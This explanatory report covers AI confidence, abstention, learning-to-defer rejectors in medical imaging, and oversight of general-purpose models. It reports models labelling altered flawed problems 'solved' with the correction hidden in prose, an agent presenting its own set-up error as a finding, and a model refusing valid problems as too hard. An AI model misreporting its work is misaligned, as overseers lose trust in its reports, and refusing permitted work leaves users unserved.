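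Stating the threshold doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. Moon tested 12 versions of small open models with a 75% threshold. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have increased it. The models barely used the threshold even when Moon told them the probability that an answer was right.

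Larger models do respond to the threshold, but imperfectly. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that the confidence of Gemma 27B, an open model from Google, predicted when it would abstain, but a one-point rise in confidence offset only about two-thirds of a one-point rise in the threshold. Moon also reports a later test by Kalai and colleagues in which four leading models abstained more as the threshold rose. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four still scored worse than a model that always abstained.

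### What models learn from predicting their own accuracy

Developers could train a model to predict whether its answers will be right. Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, did this with ten small open models and multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic. Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). Afterwards, the correlation was 0.73 on topics that weren't in the training.

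That looks like a success, but Yax and colleagues found that the models had learned two different things. On questions close to the training examples, their confidence tracked accuracy. On more distant topics, it mostly tracked how consistently they would choose the same option:

consistency = 1 − *H*/log *M*

Here *M* is the number of options and *H* is the entropy of the model's choice among them, calculated as in semantic entropy but with options in place of meanings. Consistency ranges from 0, when the model picks every option equally often, to 1, when it always picks the same one.

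Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 97% and each of the others 1%. Its accuracy on that question is 97% if the favoured option is right and 1% if it is wrong, but its consistency is 0.88 in both cases. A model that has learned to report its consistency will therefore be just as confident when it consistently favours a wrong answer as when it consistently favours the right one.

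This happened in the medical questions, where one model's confidence on new topics correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). The model never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the rate for random guessing among four options, although it reliably chose the wrong option on many questions. On arithmetic, where the new topics were much closer to the old ones, the correlation was 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency.

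Consistency is still useful, because a competent model is usually right when it is consistent. But this training seems to miss the same errors that semantic entropy misses, except on questions similar to ones developers already have answers to. Yax and colleagues did not test larger models or models that can reason before answering, which might learn something more general.

### Difficult tasks and failing attempts

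Training on longer tasks has a similar limitation. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small open model to state its confidence at every step of tasks such as online shopping and doing household chores in a text-based world. The reward was 1 − (*c* − *Y*)², where *c* is the stated confidence and *Y* is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails. The average reward is highest when the stated confidence matches the true chance of success. If that chance is 30%, stating 30% earns 0.79 on average, while stating 90% earns 0.43.

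In recorded attempts from three environments, training raised the AUROC of the model's confidence from near chance to 0.68, 0.72 and 0.85. But a simple formula based only on the number of steps so far and the length of the output scored 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80. Longer attempts are more likely to fail, so the formula can predict failure without the model's confidence. When Hathidara controlled for step number and length, the trained confidence still did better than chance, so training had also taught the model something else.

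Hathidara separated an agent's ability to recognise which tasks are hard for it from its ability to recognise that a particular attempt is going badly. A single AUROC mixes the two. Suppose an agent succeeds in 90% of attempts at an easy task and 10% at a hard one, and attempts both equally often. If it always states a 90% chance of success for the easy task and 10% for the hard one, its overall AUROC is 0.90. But its AUROC within each task is 0.5, because it gives successful and failed attempts the same score.

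From its first step, the trained agent recognised which tasks it would fail, but it was much less able to distinguish good attempts from bad ones at the same task. Such an agent could help an overseer decide what to delegate, but it would be less help in choosing between finished attempts or spotting an occasional failure on a task it usually completes.

### Noticing a flaw and reporting it

A model that notices something is wrong may still not report it where the overseer will look. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem*, gave 14 models 30 mechanics problems, each in two versions, one solvable and one with a detail that made it physically impossible. The models had to end each reply with the status "solved" or "cannot solve", and the prompt didn't warn them that a problem might be flawed.

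In one problem, a loaded beam rests on a bed that can push up on it but can't hold it down. The beam's left end should lift by 3.49 mm, but in the flawed version a gauge shows it moving down by 2.84 mm. GPT-6 Astra pointed out the contradiction and answered "cannot solve". Claude Fable 5.1 also pointed it out, but worked out the answer without the gauge reading and reported "solved". Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted the gauge reading and based its calculation on it.

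Three models, including GPT-6 Astra, each rejected all 30 flawed problems. Fable 5.1 and two other recent Claude models, given the same 30 each, failed to reject 12 of the total 90. The models stated the flaw in all 12 replies, but in 11 they answered a corrected problem and reported the original as solved. In five of those 11, they mentioned the correction only in the accompanying prose, where an engineer reading the whole reply would probably notice it but software reading only the status would not.

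The available statuses may be part of the reason, since neither "solved" nor "cannot solve" quite describes an answer to a corrected problem. Older models had other difficulties too. In 14 of the 30 problems, Claude Sonnet 5 ran a check that should have exposed the flaw, but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Yang and Wang used AI raters to sort the replies into these categories, without human validation.

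A refusal doesn't prove that a model has detected anything wrong either. The open model gpt-oss-120b rejected 10 of the flawed problems but also 14 of the valid ones. Each time, its only stated reason was that the calculation was too hard to do by hand.

Yang and Wang then retested four models from one provider, replacing the "cannot solve" status with "flawed" and asking the models to name and explain any defect. Three of the four rejected significantly more impossible problems, but three also solved fewer valid ones.

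## Algorithms that decide when to hand a case to a person

People are often bad at choosing between their own answer and an AI's. Instead of showing them a confidence score or a refusal and letting them decide, developers can automate the choice with a rejector, a rule or trained model that decides in each case whether the AI or a person answers.

### A threshold on confidence

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, trace this idea to a 1970 paper by Chow on classifiers that can decline to answer. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing, and passing the case to a person costs *c*. If the classifier's most likely label has a probability *p* of being right, giving that label costs 1 − *p* on average, and any other label costs at least as much. Handing the case over is cheaper when *c* is less than 1 − *p*, which gives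 Chow's rule:

hand over if *p* < 1 − *c*

If *c* is 0.2, the AI answers when its confidence is at least 80% and hands the rest to a person. A lower *c* sends more cases to people and usually makes the AI's remaining answers more accurate. Researchers call this selective prediction.

No other rule has a lower average cost if the probabilities are accurate and *c* is the same for every case. A constant *c* makes sense if the person is always right and the only cost is their time, or if they are equally accurate on every case. When their accuracy varies, the rule can make bad choices. The table shows four invented kinds of case, all equally common. The rule in the last column hands a case over only if the person is more than five percentage points more likely than the AI to be right.

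| AI's chance of being right | Person's chance of being right | Chow's rule with *c* = 0.2 | Comparing the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 60% | Person | AI |
| 85% | 98% | AI | Person |
| 55% | 90% | Person | Person |
| 95% | 90% | AI | AI |
| Overall accuracy | | 82.5% | 88.3% |

In the top row, Chow's rule hands over a case that the AI has a 70% chance of getting right to a person who has a 60% chance, and it takes up the person's time as well. In the next row, it keeps a case that the person would almost certainly get right. Both rules hand over half of the cases, but the rule that compares the AI's chance of being right with the person's is almost six percentage points more accurate. Chow's rule is also less accurate here than giving every case to the person, who would be right 84.5% of the time.

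### Comparing the AI with the person

Madras and colleagues proposed a way to make this comparison, called learning to defer, in 2018. It uses the person's past answers as well as the AI's. Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *To Ask or Not to Ask*, write out the loss that it tries to minimise. In its usual form, the loss for one case is:

loss = (1 − *r*) × [AI wrong] + *r* × ([person wrong] + *d*)

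Here *r* is 1 if the rejector hands the case over and 0 if the AI answers. Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise, and *d* is the penalty for using the person's time. Among cases that look the same to the rejector, the average loss is the AI's error rate if the AI answers, and the person's error rate plus *d* if the person does. The best rejector therefore hands a case over when the person's chance of being right exceeds the AI's by more than *d*. The last column of the table follows this rule with *d* at 0.05.

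People may only have time for a fixed share of cases, say a tenth. Pugnana and colleagues prove that the best policy is then to hand over the tenth where a person is expected to help most, leaving out any where a person wouldn't help.

Even a perfect rejector can only choose between the AI's answer and the person's, and sometimes neither has enough information to be right. In an example from Pugnana and colleagues, the right answer depends on two yes-or-no facts and is different for each of the four combinations. The AI knows one fact, perhaps from the patient's vital signs, and the doctor knows the other from talking to the patient. Each can rule out two of the four answers but has to guess between the remaining two, so whichever one the rejector picks will be right half the time. If the doctor told the AI the missing fact, the AI could be right every time.

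### Training a rejector

Developers can't easily minimise this loss directly. They train a neural network by making small changes to its weights in whatever direction reduces the loss, but this loss changes only when a decision flips. A small change usually flips no decisions, so it doesn't show which direction is better. Developers therefore minimise a surrogate, a smooth loss used in its place.

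Mozannar and Sontag proposed a widely used surrogate in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020). It treats "hand over" as an additional label. A classifier for cats, dogs and foxes then has four softmax probabilities, and the surrogate for one photo is:

−log *p*(right label) − [person right] × log *p*(hand over)

The first term rewards the classifier for giving the right label a high probability. The second rewards it for giving "hand over" a high probability whenever the person labeled that photo correctly.

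Suppose that among photos of a certain kind, 70% show a cat, 20% a dog and 10% a fox, and the person is right on 60% of them. The average surrogate loss is:

−0.7 log *p*(cat) − 0.2 log *p*(dog) − 0.1 log *p*(fox) − 0.6 log *p*(hand over)

This sum is smallest when the probabilities are in proportion to the numbers in front of the logarithms. Those numbers add up to 1.6, so "cat" gets 0.7/1.6, or 44%, and "hand over" gets 0.6/1.6, or 37.5%. "Cat" is the highest of the four, so the AI answers. If the person were right on 90% of the photos, the total would be 1.9, "hand over" would get 47% and "cat" 37%, and the person would get the photo. In both cases, minimising the surrogate leads to the same decision as directly comparing the AI's chance of being right with the person's, with *d* at zero.

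Researchers call a surrogate loss consistent if minimising it also minimises the system's error, given unlimited data and a model that can represent any function. Real networks can't represent every function, so Mozannar, Lang and colleagues studied a different guarantee, realizable consistency, in *Who Should Predict?* (2023). If some classifier and rejector that the developers could have trained would together make no mistakes, minimising a realizable-consistent surrogate finds such a pair.

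It is hard to achieve both guarantees at once. According to *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024), the 2020 surrogate lacks the newer guarantee, and the 2023 team couldn't prove or disprove that their own surrogate was consistent in the original sense. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) describes later losses that have both, at least when costs are constant. Neither guarantee covers a rejector trained on only a few hundred cases, or one that receives cases unlike those it was trained on.

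The surrogate above trains the classifier and the rejector jointly, which lets the classifier specialise. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of case, and a small AI trained by itself gets 80% of each right. A person gets 95% of one kind right and 60% of the other. If the person takes the kind they are good at and the AI takes the rest, 87.5% of all cases are decided correctly. Joint training might produce an AI that gets 90% of its own kind right but only 60% of the person's, which would raise the total to 92.5%. The disadvantage is that when the rejector wrongly leaves the person's cases with this AI, it gets 40% of them wrong instead of 20%.

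In a two-stage method, developers leave the AI unchanged and train only the rejector. This is often the only option in medicine, where regulators or the manufacturer might not let a hospital change the AI.

### CoDoC

Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, built CoDoC, a two-stage system for such cases. *Nature Medicine* published a version of the paper in 2023. CoDoC needs only three facts about each past case: the AI's confidence that disease is present, the clinician's opinion, and the true diagnosis, for instance from a biopsy. It never uses the images.

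CoDoC uses these records to estimate how often the AI and the clinicians are right at each confidence score. It then hands a new case to a clinician if the clinicians did better at that score. *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023) illustrates the typical result, in which CoDoC accepts the AI's diagnosis when the score is very low or very high and hands over the cases in between.

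Few past cases have exactly the same score, so CoDoC smooths its estimates across similar scores. An older method searches for the cut-offs that would have worked best in the past, but many cut-offs can fit a small set of records equally well. The two methods performed almost identically with large sets of records, but CoDoC did better on new cases when the set was small.

The main test used mammograms from 25,856 women in England, 414 of whom had a cancer that a biopsy confirmed within 39 months. In English screening, two readers normally examine each mammogram, and an arbitration process can add another opinion. In the table, sensitivity is the share of cancers caught, and specificity is the share of healthy women cleared.

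| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Two readers with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC, set to catch more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC, set to reduce false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |

With the last setting, CoDoC was at least as good as the two readers on both measures and cut human readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman. The paper's summary gives a 25% reduction in false positives, but these specificities imply about 20%.

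The other setting's specificity is one point below the readers'. The researchers counted this as no worse because they allowed a margin of five points. For every 1,800 or so women screened in a population like this one, that setting would find one more cancer and give about 18 more healthy women a false alarm.

CoDoC also did well with a different AI at a US hospital. It matched the radiologists' sensitivity of 96.7%, raised specificity from 84.5% to 90.9% and roughly halved the number of readings. But the test set contained only about 30 cancers, so one more missed cancer would have lowered the sensitivity by about three points.

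For tuberculosis, Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC with five commercial AI systems on chest X-rays from almost 24,000 people in Dhaka, Bangladesh. The task was to decide who needed a more expensive laboratory test. For three of the systems, CoDoC improved specificity by 1.7 to 5 points over the AI alone, but a person had to read the X-rays of one in every three or four people. CoDoC did not improve on the two most accurate systems.

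The researchers then checked whether a better rule could have helped those two. They allowed up to ten separate ranges of scores to go to a radiologist and chose the ranges using the test cases themselves, which gave the rule an unfair advantage. Even then, the results were hardly better than the AI alone. The AI's score was not enough to identify the cases where the radiologists would do better. A rejector with more information, such as the image, might still identify them.

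All of these results come from old records. The researchers looked up what clinicians had decided and assumed they would have made the same decisions if CoDoC had handed them the cases. Dvijotham and Cemgil describe the work as purely theoretical and say none of it took place in a real clinic. The MASAI trial tested a related workflow with working radiologists, but a radiologist still read every mammogram. If CoDoC cut readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman, about two-thirds of the mammograms would have no human reader.

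Others have adopted the approach. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a system for grading liver scarring in which radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis and the AI at early scarring. Choosing between them reduced the number of scans that needed a radiologist by 74% to 92%.

### Adding an assisted reader

A rejector can choose between an AI alone, a person alone, and a person who sees the AI's output. Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) added the third option in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*. They tested it on Collab-CXR, a public collection of 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read both with and without AI help. For each image, the system had to judge whether each of 14 findings, such as a fracture or an enlarged heart, was present. They then repeated the test on two larger collections.

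| Accuracy | Collab-CXR | CheXpert | VinDr-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 92.0% | 91.0% | 93.3% |
| Radiologists alone | 91.9% | 90.2% | 94.0% |
| Radiologists with AI help | 92.3% | 90.1% | 93.9% |
| Best ordinary deferral | 92.0% | 95.0% | 95.3% |
| Best deferral with an assisted option | 97.5% | 98.8% | 96.9% |

On Collab-CXR, ordinary deferral was no better than the AI alone, but the additional option removed about two-thirds of the errors. The best rejector handed over 38.2% of the decisions.

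That rejector was a small neural network, and it did just as well when its only input was the name of the finding. With only that input, a rejector can only apply a fixed rule to each finding, such as giving all fractures to the AI and all cases of fluid around the lungs to an assisted radiologist, however difficult the individual X-ray is. For such a rule to be right 97.5% of the time, the options must differ greatly in accuracy from one finding to another. Adding information from the images made this network less accurate, so the experiment offers little evidence that a rejector can identify which images an AI will get wrong.

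A fixed rule for each finding would also save less work than the 38.2% suggests. If radiologists have to judge even one of the 14 findings on every image, they have to open every image.

Different combinations of radiologists had read different images, so Sun and colleagues pooled their estimates into one hypothetical reader for the comparison. A hospital would hand each case to an actual radiologist, whose strengths and weaknesses might differ from those of the pooled reader. The researchers repeated the experiment with 20 random splits of the data, but every split used the same 324 images.

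The other two collections don't independently support the gain from assistance, because nobody had recorded how radiologists read those images with AI help. Sun and colleagues simulated both the AI and the assisted radiologists by changing a set share of the true answers to wrong ones, with a different share for each finding. This built in the kind of difference between findings that a rejector could exploit.

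The experiment also tests the theory. A rejector trained with a formal surrogate loss reached only 94.4% on Collab-CXR, and simpler methods did better on all three collections. A guarantee that assumes unlimited data may be of little use with a few hundred images.

### The rejector's own zone of competence

A rejector learns from past cases, so it has its own zone of competence. CoDoC, for example, decides using only the AI's score. Suppose that on past cases with scores above 0.95, the AI was right 98% of the time and radiologists 94%, so CoDoC leaves such cases to the AI. A hospital then buys a new scanner, and the AI's accuracy at those scores falls to 70%, while the radiologists' stays at 94%. CoDoC keeps leaving these cases to the AI because their scores are still above 0.95.

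Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC at a US screening centre whose patients were not in the AI's training data. The AI's accuracy fell, as expected. They then trained a new rejector on several thousand local cases. The combined system was 6.9 points more sensitive or 3.2 points more specific than the centre's radiologists, depending on the setting, with 55% fewer readings. They also report an improvement over both the AI and the clinicians after using only 40 local cases.

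This is encouraging for planned moves to a new hospital. But the researchers knew that the population was new, and they had local cases with confirmed diagnoses. If nobody notices a change, nobody will know to retrain the rejector. Confirmed diagnoses can also be slow to arrive. The English mammography data, for example, needed up to 39 months of follow-up.

Giving the rejector a novelty score as well as a confidence score would help with some of these changes, though novelty detectors have the limits described earlier.

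### Estimating how accurate people are

To compare an AI with a person, the rejector needs an estimate of how likely the person is to be right on that particular kind of case, because a general average can be badly wrong. Individual volunteers correctly labelled 96.1% of the wildlife photos that Bondi and colleagues used to build their rejector. When the researchers gave other people a selection of the photos that the rejector had handed over, those people were right only about 60% of the time. They may have been less skilled than the volunteers, but their accuracy was probably lower mainly because photos that an AI classifies with low confidence are often hard for people too.

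More specific estimates need a lot of data. If a radiologist is right on 90% of a certain kind of case, it takes about 400 past cases with known answers to measure that to within three points. The rejector needs that many for every kind of case it distinguishes, and possibly for every radiologist. Once the system is in use, people see only the cases it hands over, so nobody learns how well they would have done on the others.

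Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025), in *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, note that ordinary rejectors work poorly with people who weren't in the training data. They trained a model to predict a person's errors from a small sample of their past answers, as few as 20 labelled images. A rejector trained on these predictions soon performed almost as well as one trained on complete records. However, the ten experts were simulated. On the two datasets with ten categories, each expert was always right about eight categories and always wrong about the other two. Real people's mistakes are much less regular and would probably take more examples to learn.

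Separate estimates for each person may not always be necessary. When Dvijotham and colleagues applied CoDoC to English mammogram readers whose decisions it had not learned from, it improved sensitivity, specificity or both for each of them. A rule based on typical readers can work well if readers tend to struggle with similar cases.

### When advice disappears

Almost all of this research assumes that people judge a case the same way whether or not an AI has handed it to them. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on 259 clinicians. As in the team's earlier experiment, the patients had acute respiratory failure, and an AI estimated how likely each of three possible causes was. Clinicians treated three patients without AI and then six with it. One group saw every prediction. For the other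 group, the system hid the wrong ones and displayed a message that the model "defers to you".

The table covers only the conditions for which the AI's prediction was one that the system would hide.

| | Right treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Prediction shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Prediction hidden | 55% | 42% | 41% |

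Hiding a prediction raised clinicians' accuracy by five points, to 55%. A simulation would have shown a 12-point gain, because it would assume that clinicians return to their unaided accuracy of 62%. Hiding wrong predictions stopped clinicians from giving unneeded treatments, but they missed as many needed ones as when they saw the wrong advice. The overall shortfall from 62% to 55% could be due to chance, but the increase in missed treatments was statistically significant.

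Clinicians may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that the condition was absent, especially since the AI's predictions for the other conditions were still on the screen. A brief instruction doesn't seem to be enough to prevent this, because they had to confirm before starting that they understood a missing prediction didn't mean the condition was present or absent. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice and by only two points among those who had. Jabbour and colleagues didn't test whether this difference could be due to chance, and the experienced users were also older and more likely to be physicians.

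The order of the cases might account for some of the effect. Everyone first treated the patients without AI, and missed treatments then rose by about ten points in both groups. Fatigue or haste later in the survey could have contributed, and no group worked without AI throughout for comparison.

The experiment also favored selective prediction because the researchers used the patients' true diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. The system therefore hid every wrong prediction and very few right ones. A real rejector would show some wrong predictions and hide more of the right ones.

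Bondi and colleagues had found a more favourable effect with a simpler task. They showed 198 people 80 photos from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti and asked whether an animal was present. The AI had deferred to people on every photo, but the accompanying message varied. People were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% when they were told only that the AI had deferred. The researchers suggest that people inferred the photo was difficult and concentrated harder.

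Showing the AI's prediction lowered accuracy. On photos that the AI got wrong, people who saw only its prediction were right 41.9% of the time, compared with 50.6% with the other messages. The researchers had chosen the photos so that the AI was right on exactly half. It was right on 57.7% of all the photos it handed over to people, so its predictions would be slightly more useful in practice than in the experiment.

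When the AI deferred in the wildlife experiment, people had one question to answer and no advice. The clinicians had several related questions and advice on only some of them, so they had more opportunity to infer something from the missing advice. If that explains the different results, a hospital might do better to hide all of the AI's predictions for a patient when any one of them is unreliable, although neither experiment tested this.

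### An unusual mix of cases

Deferral also gives people a different mix of cases from the one they would see in ordinary work. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays, where the rarer of two classes made up 3.2% of the training images. When the methods handed over about a tenth of all images, they handed over between 38% and 48% of the rare class. This may be justified, because an AI has fewer examples of a rare condition to learn from and may well need more help with it.

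To measure the effect on people, the researchers asked 226 participants to classify 150 images of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. For some participants the two types were equally common, and for others one type made up 90% of the images. Participants got no feedback. Those who saw an even mix classified 75% of the images correctly, compared with about 65% for those who saw mostly one type.

People made the additional errors on the common type of galaxy. They correctly identified 62% of smooth galaxies when nearly all the galaxies were smooth, 72% with an even mix and 79% when smooth galaxies were rare. In medical screening, by contrast, people tend to miss whatever is rare. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that participants expected a more even mix and began to doubt themselves after giving the same answer many times in a row. Consistent with this, people in the lopsided groups who switched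 answers after a long run of identical ones were more likely to be wrong.

Experts who get feedback, or who know that a rejector has selected the cases, may not react this way. The researchers propose telling people that the mix may be uneven, which would be easy to try. Either way, if a rejector relies on people's accuracy with an ordinary mix of cases, its estimate of that accuracy could be off by about ten points once it changes the mix.

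### Choosing what to show

If people's answers depend on what an AI shows them, the rejector can take that into account. Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, propose a method for this. For each case, the system chooses whether to ask a person, what to show them, and how to combine their answer with the AI's. The loss is:

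(1 − *r*) × (AI's error) + *r* × (error of the combined answer + cost of asking)

This loss is much like the earlier one, but the person's answer now depends on what the system shows. The system learns from past interactions how accurate the final answer is likely to be under each option. Suppose the options for one case are as follows.

| Option | Chance of a right final answer | Net value if asking costs 0.02 | Net value if asking costs 0.06 |
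|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers alone | 80% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Ask, showing nothing | 78% | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Ask, with a warning that the case is hard | 84% | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Ask, showing the AI's prediction | 81% | 0.79 | 0.75 |

When people have time to spare, the best option is to ask a person and include a warning. A rejector that considered only unaided people would leave the case to the AI, because an unaided person is less accurate than the AI here. When the clinic is busy, the AI should answer alone. The estimated chances stay the same, so the system can adjust to the change in workload without retraining. Ordinary methods generally need retraining.

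Gao and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, their method does nearly as well as the best policy in a comparison set. One condition is that the past data adequately covers the relevant options. A hospital that has always shown the AI's prediction has no records of what its doctors do when they see only a warning, so it would have to try the alternatives on real or simulated cases first.

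The method matched or outperformed the alternatives in three sets of tests. One used a simulator of human responses based on real interactions, another used recorded interactions between radiologists and an AI, and the third involved predicting house prices. Radiologists who work with such a system for months may respond differently from those in the recordings, for instance by ignoring a warning that appears on most of their cases.

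## Overseeing general-purpose models whose work is hard to check

Deferral is simplest when the AI and the person answer the same short question, such as whether an X-ray shows a fracture. A general-purpose model may instead spend hours writing software or a research report, and a person who checked every step would save little time by using it. The natural compromise is oversight by exception, in which the model does the work and a person steps in only when it is out of its depth. The argument for this arrangement has four premises:

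1. Someone or something notices when the model leaves its zone of competence.
2. The person who takes over does better than the model would have.
3. People keep the skill to take over, although the model does most of the work.
4. Training hasn't shaped the model's answers and warnings to win approval whether or not they are right.

### Rare failures and the break-even ratio

The hypothetical AI from the first section is right on 95% of ordinary cases and 60% of cases outside its zone, and its overseer is right on 80% of both. When 10% of cases are outside the zone, overriding the AI breaks even if *h* (the share of outside cases overridden) is 6.75 times *f* (the share of ordinary cases overridden). If the AI improves until only 1% of cases are outside, the break-even ratio rises to about 74.

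An overseer who caught 44% of the outside cases would then have to override no more than one ordinary case in 170. The teaching experts described earlier caught 44% of planted errors but wrongly objected to one correct output in ten.

A good warning signal doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a score separates cases outside the model's competence from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.9, and the scores for both groups follow bell curves of equal width. Suppose also that the overseer overrides every case that scores above the threshold with the highest accuracy.

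| Cases outside the zone | AI's accuracy alone | Break-even *h*/*f* | Outside cases overridden | Ordinary cases overridden | Extra right answers per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91.5% | 6.75 | 44% | 2.5% | 545 |
| 3% | 93.95% | 24.25 | 20% | 0.4% | 62 |
| 1% | 94.65% | 74.25 | 7% | 0.05% | 7 |

As cases outside the system's competence become rarer, the threshold has to rise to avoid blocking ordinary answers, and nearly all the outside cases then get through.

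The improved AI gets 94.65% right with nobody watching, while the original gets about 92% even with the best possible use of the signal, so none of this is a reason to prefer the weaker AI. But as the model improves, a promise that someone will step in provides less assurance.

As before, the ratio falls if errors outside the zone do more harm than other errors, but they would now have to do about 74 times as much harm before overriding every case was worthwhile. People can also check an output before overriding it, which need not change any right answers. The drawback is then mostly the time it takes. If 1% of cases are outside the zone and 40% of those are wrong, one output in 250 has such an error, and each output might take hours to read.

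### Measuring where the zone lies

An overseer who knew which tasks a model fails at could check only those. Benchmark scores do not reliably show which tasks those are. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six recent models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group, and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, not even the two that rank highest on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

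A high overall ranking can also hide a weakness. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance, but rated it bad at software engineering.

An earlier round of Epoch's test shows what the failures can look like. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) scored outputs by the share of requirements they met, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back any output that fell short. The top scorers, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%. When Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their text limit so low that 22% of runs couldn't return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. The result looked plausible in the write-up, and a reader would have to inspect the set-up to find the mistake. Mollick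 (2026) similarly observes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the remaining weak spots are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors or hallucinations.

METR's time horizons are another possible way to estimate a model's zone of competence. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They also report that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

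To find the limit of a model's ability, testers need both tasks it can do and tasks it can't. When a model passes nearly everything, the result depends on a handful of failures. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 hours to 66. The choice of analysis also matters more when failures are few. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% but affected earlier models less.

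The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single horizon estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis to account for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as people usually differ from one another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A forecaster can tolerate that error, but a horizon that could be 5 hours or 20 is little help to an overseer deciding whether to check an eight-hour task.

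Task length may not be the right measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two. A rule of checking only tasks longer than ten minutes would therefore miss some that are about as risky as those it covers.

All these horizons come from tasks whose answers software can check. METR also asked models to design new evaluations, which its staff judged by hand. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the staff considered none of the designs useful, though they rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 as borderline above their bar, whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such work to remain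 hard to establish.

Records of real use give more direct evidence. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents finish its researchers' tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reported that between August and mid-October, agents did so on an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models.

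*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such records with benchmark extrapolations. At 80% success, the extrapolation gives the leading models a horizon of 26.7 hours in September, 133 times the estimate of about 12 minutes from OpenAI's internal work. The comparison is loose, because the larger number is extrapolated from an index and researchers may give agents tasks that nobody could complete. But even a gap a tenth as large would badly mislead an overseer who relied on benchmarks to decide what to check.

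### When the person is weaker

Handing a case to a person helps only if the person does better on it than the AI, and in some fields the AI is now much more accurate. In Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the AI system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians each diagnosed simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time, while physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

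Suppose the AI flags some of the very hard cases and hands them to physicians, who are right on 36% of those too. This raises accuracy only if the AI would have been wrong on more than 64% of the flagged cases. Since it is wrong on 17% overall, a flag has to be this many times as common on wrong answers as on right ones:

(0.64 / 0.36) ÷ (0.17 / 0.83) ≈ 8.7

For the emergency cases, the same calculation gives about 4.5. The teaching experts' objections were 4.4 times as common on planted errors, so a flag that sorted answers no better than those objections would just miss even this lower threshold. The real threshold is probably higher, because cases the AI gets wrong are likely to be hard for physicians too.

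The physicians in the study may be the wrong people to hand the flagged cases to. A specialist might do much better on them, and so might a physician who can examine the patient and learn something the AI was never told. Deferral can also mean ordering another test or postponing an irreversible treatment, neither of which requires the person to make a better guess than the AI.

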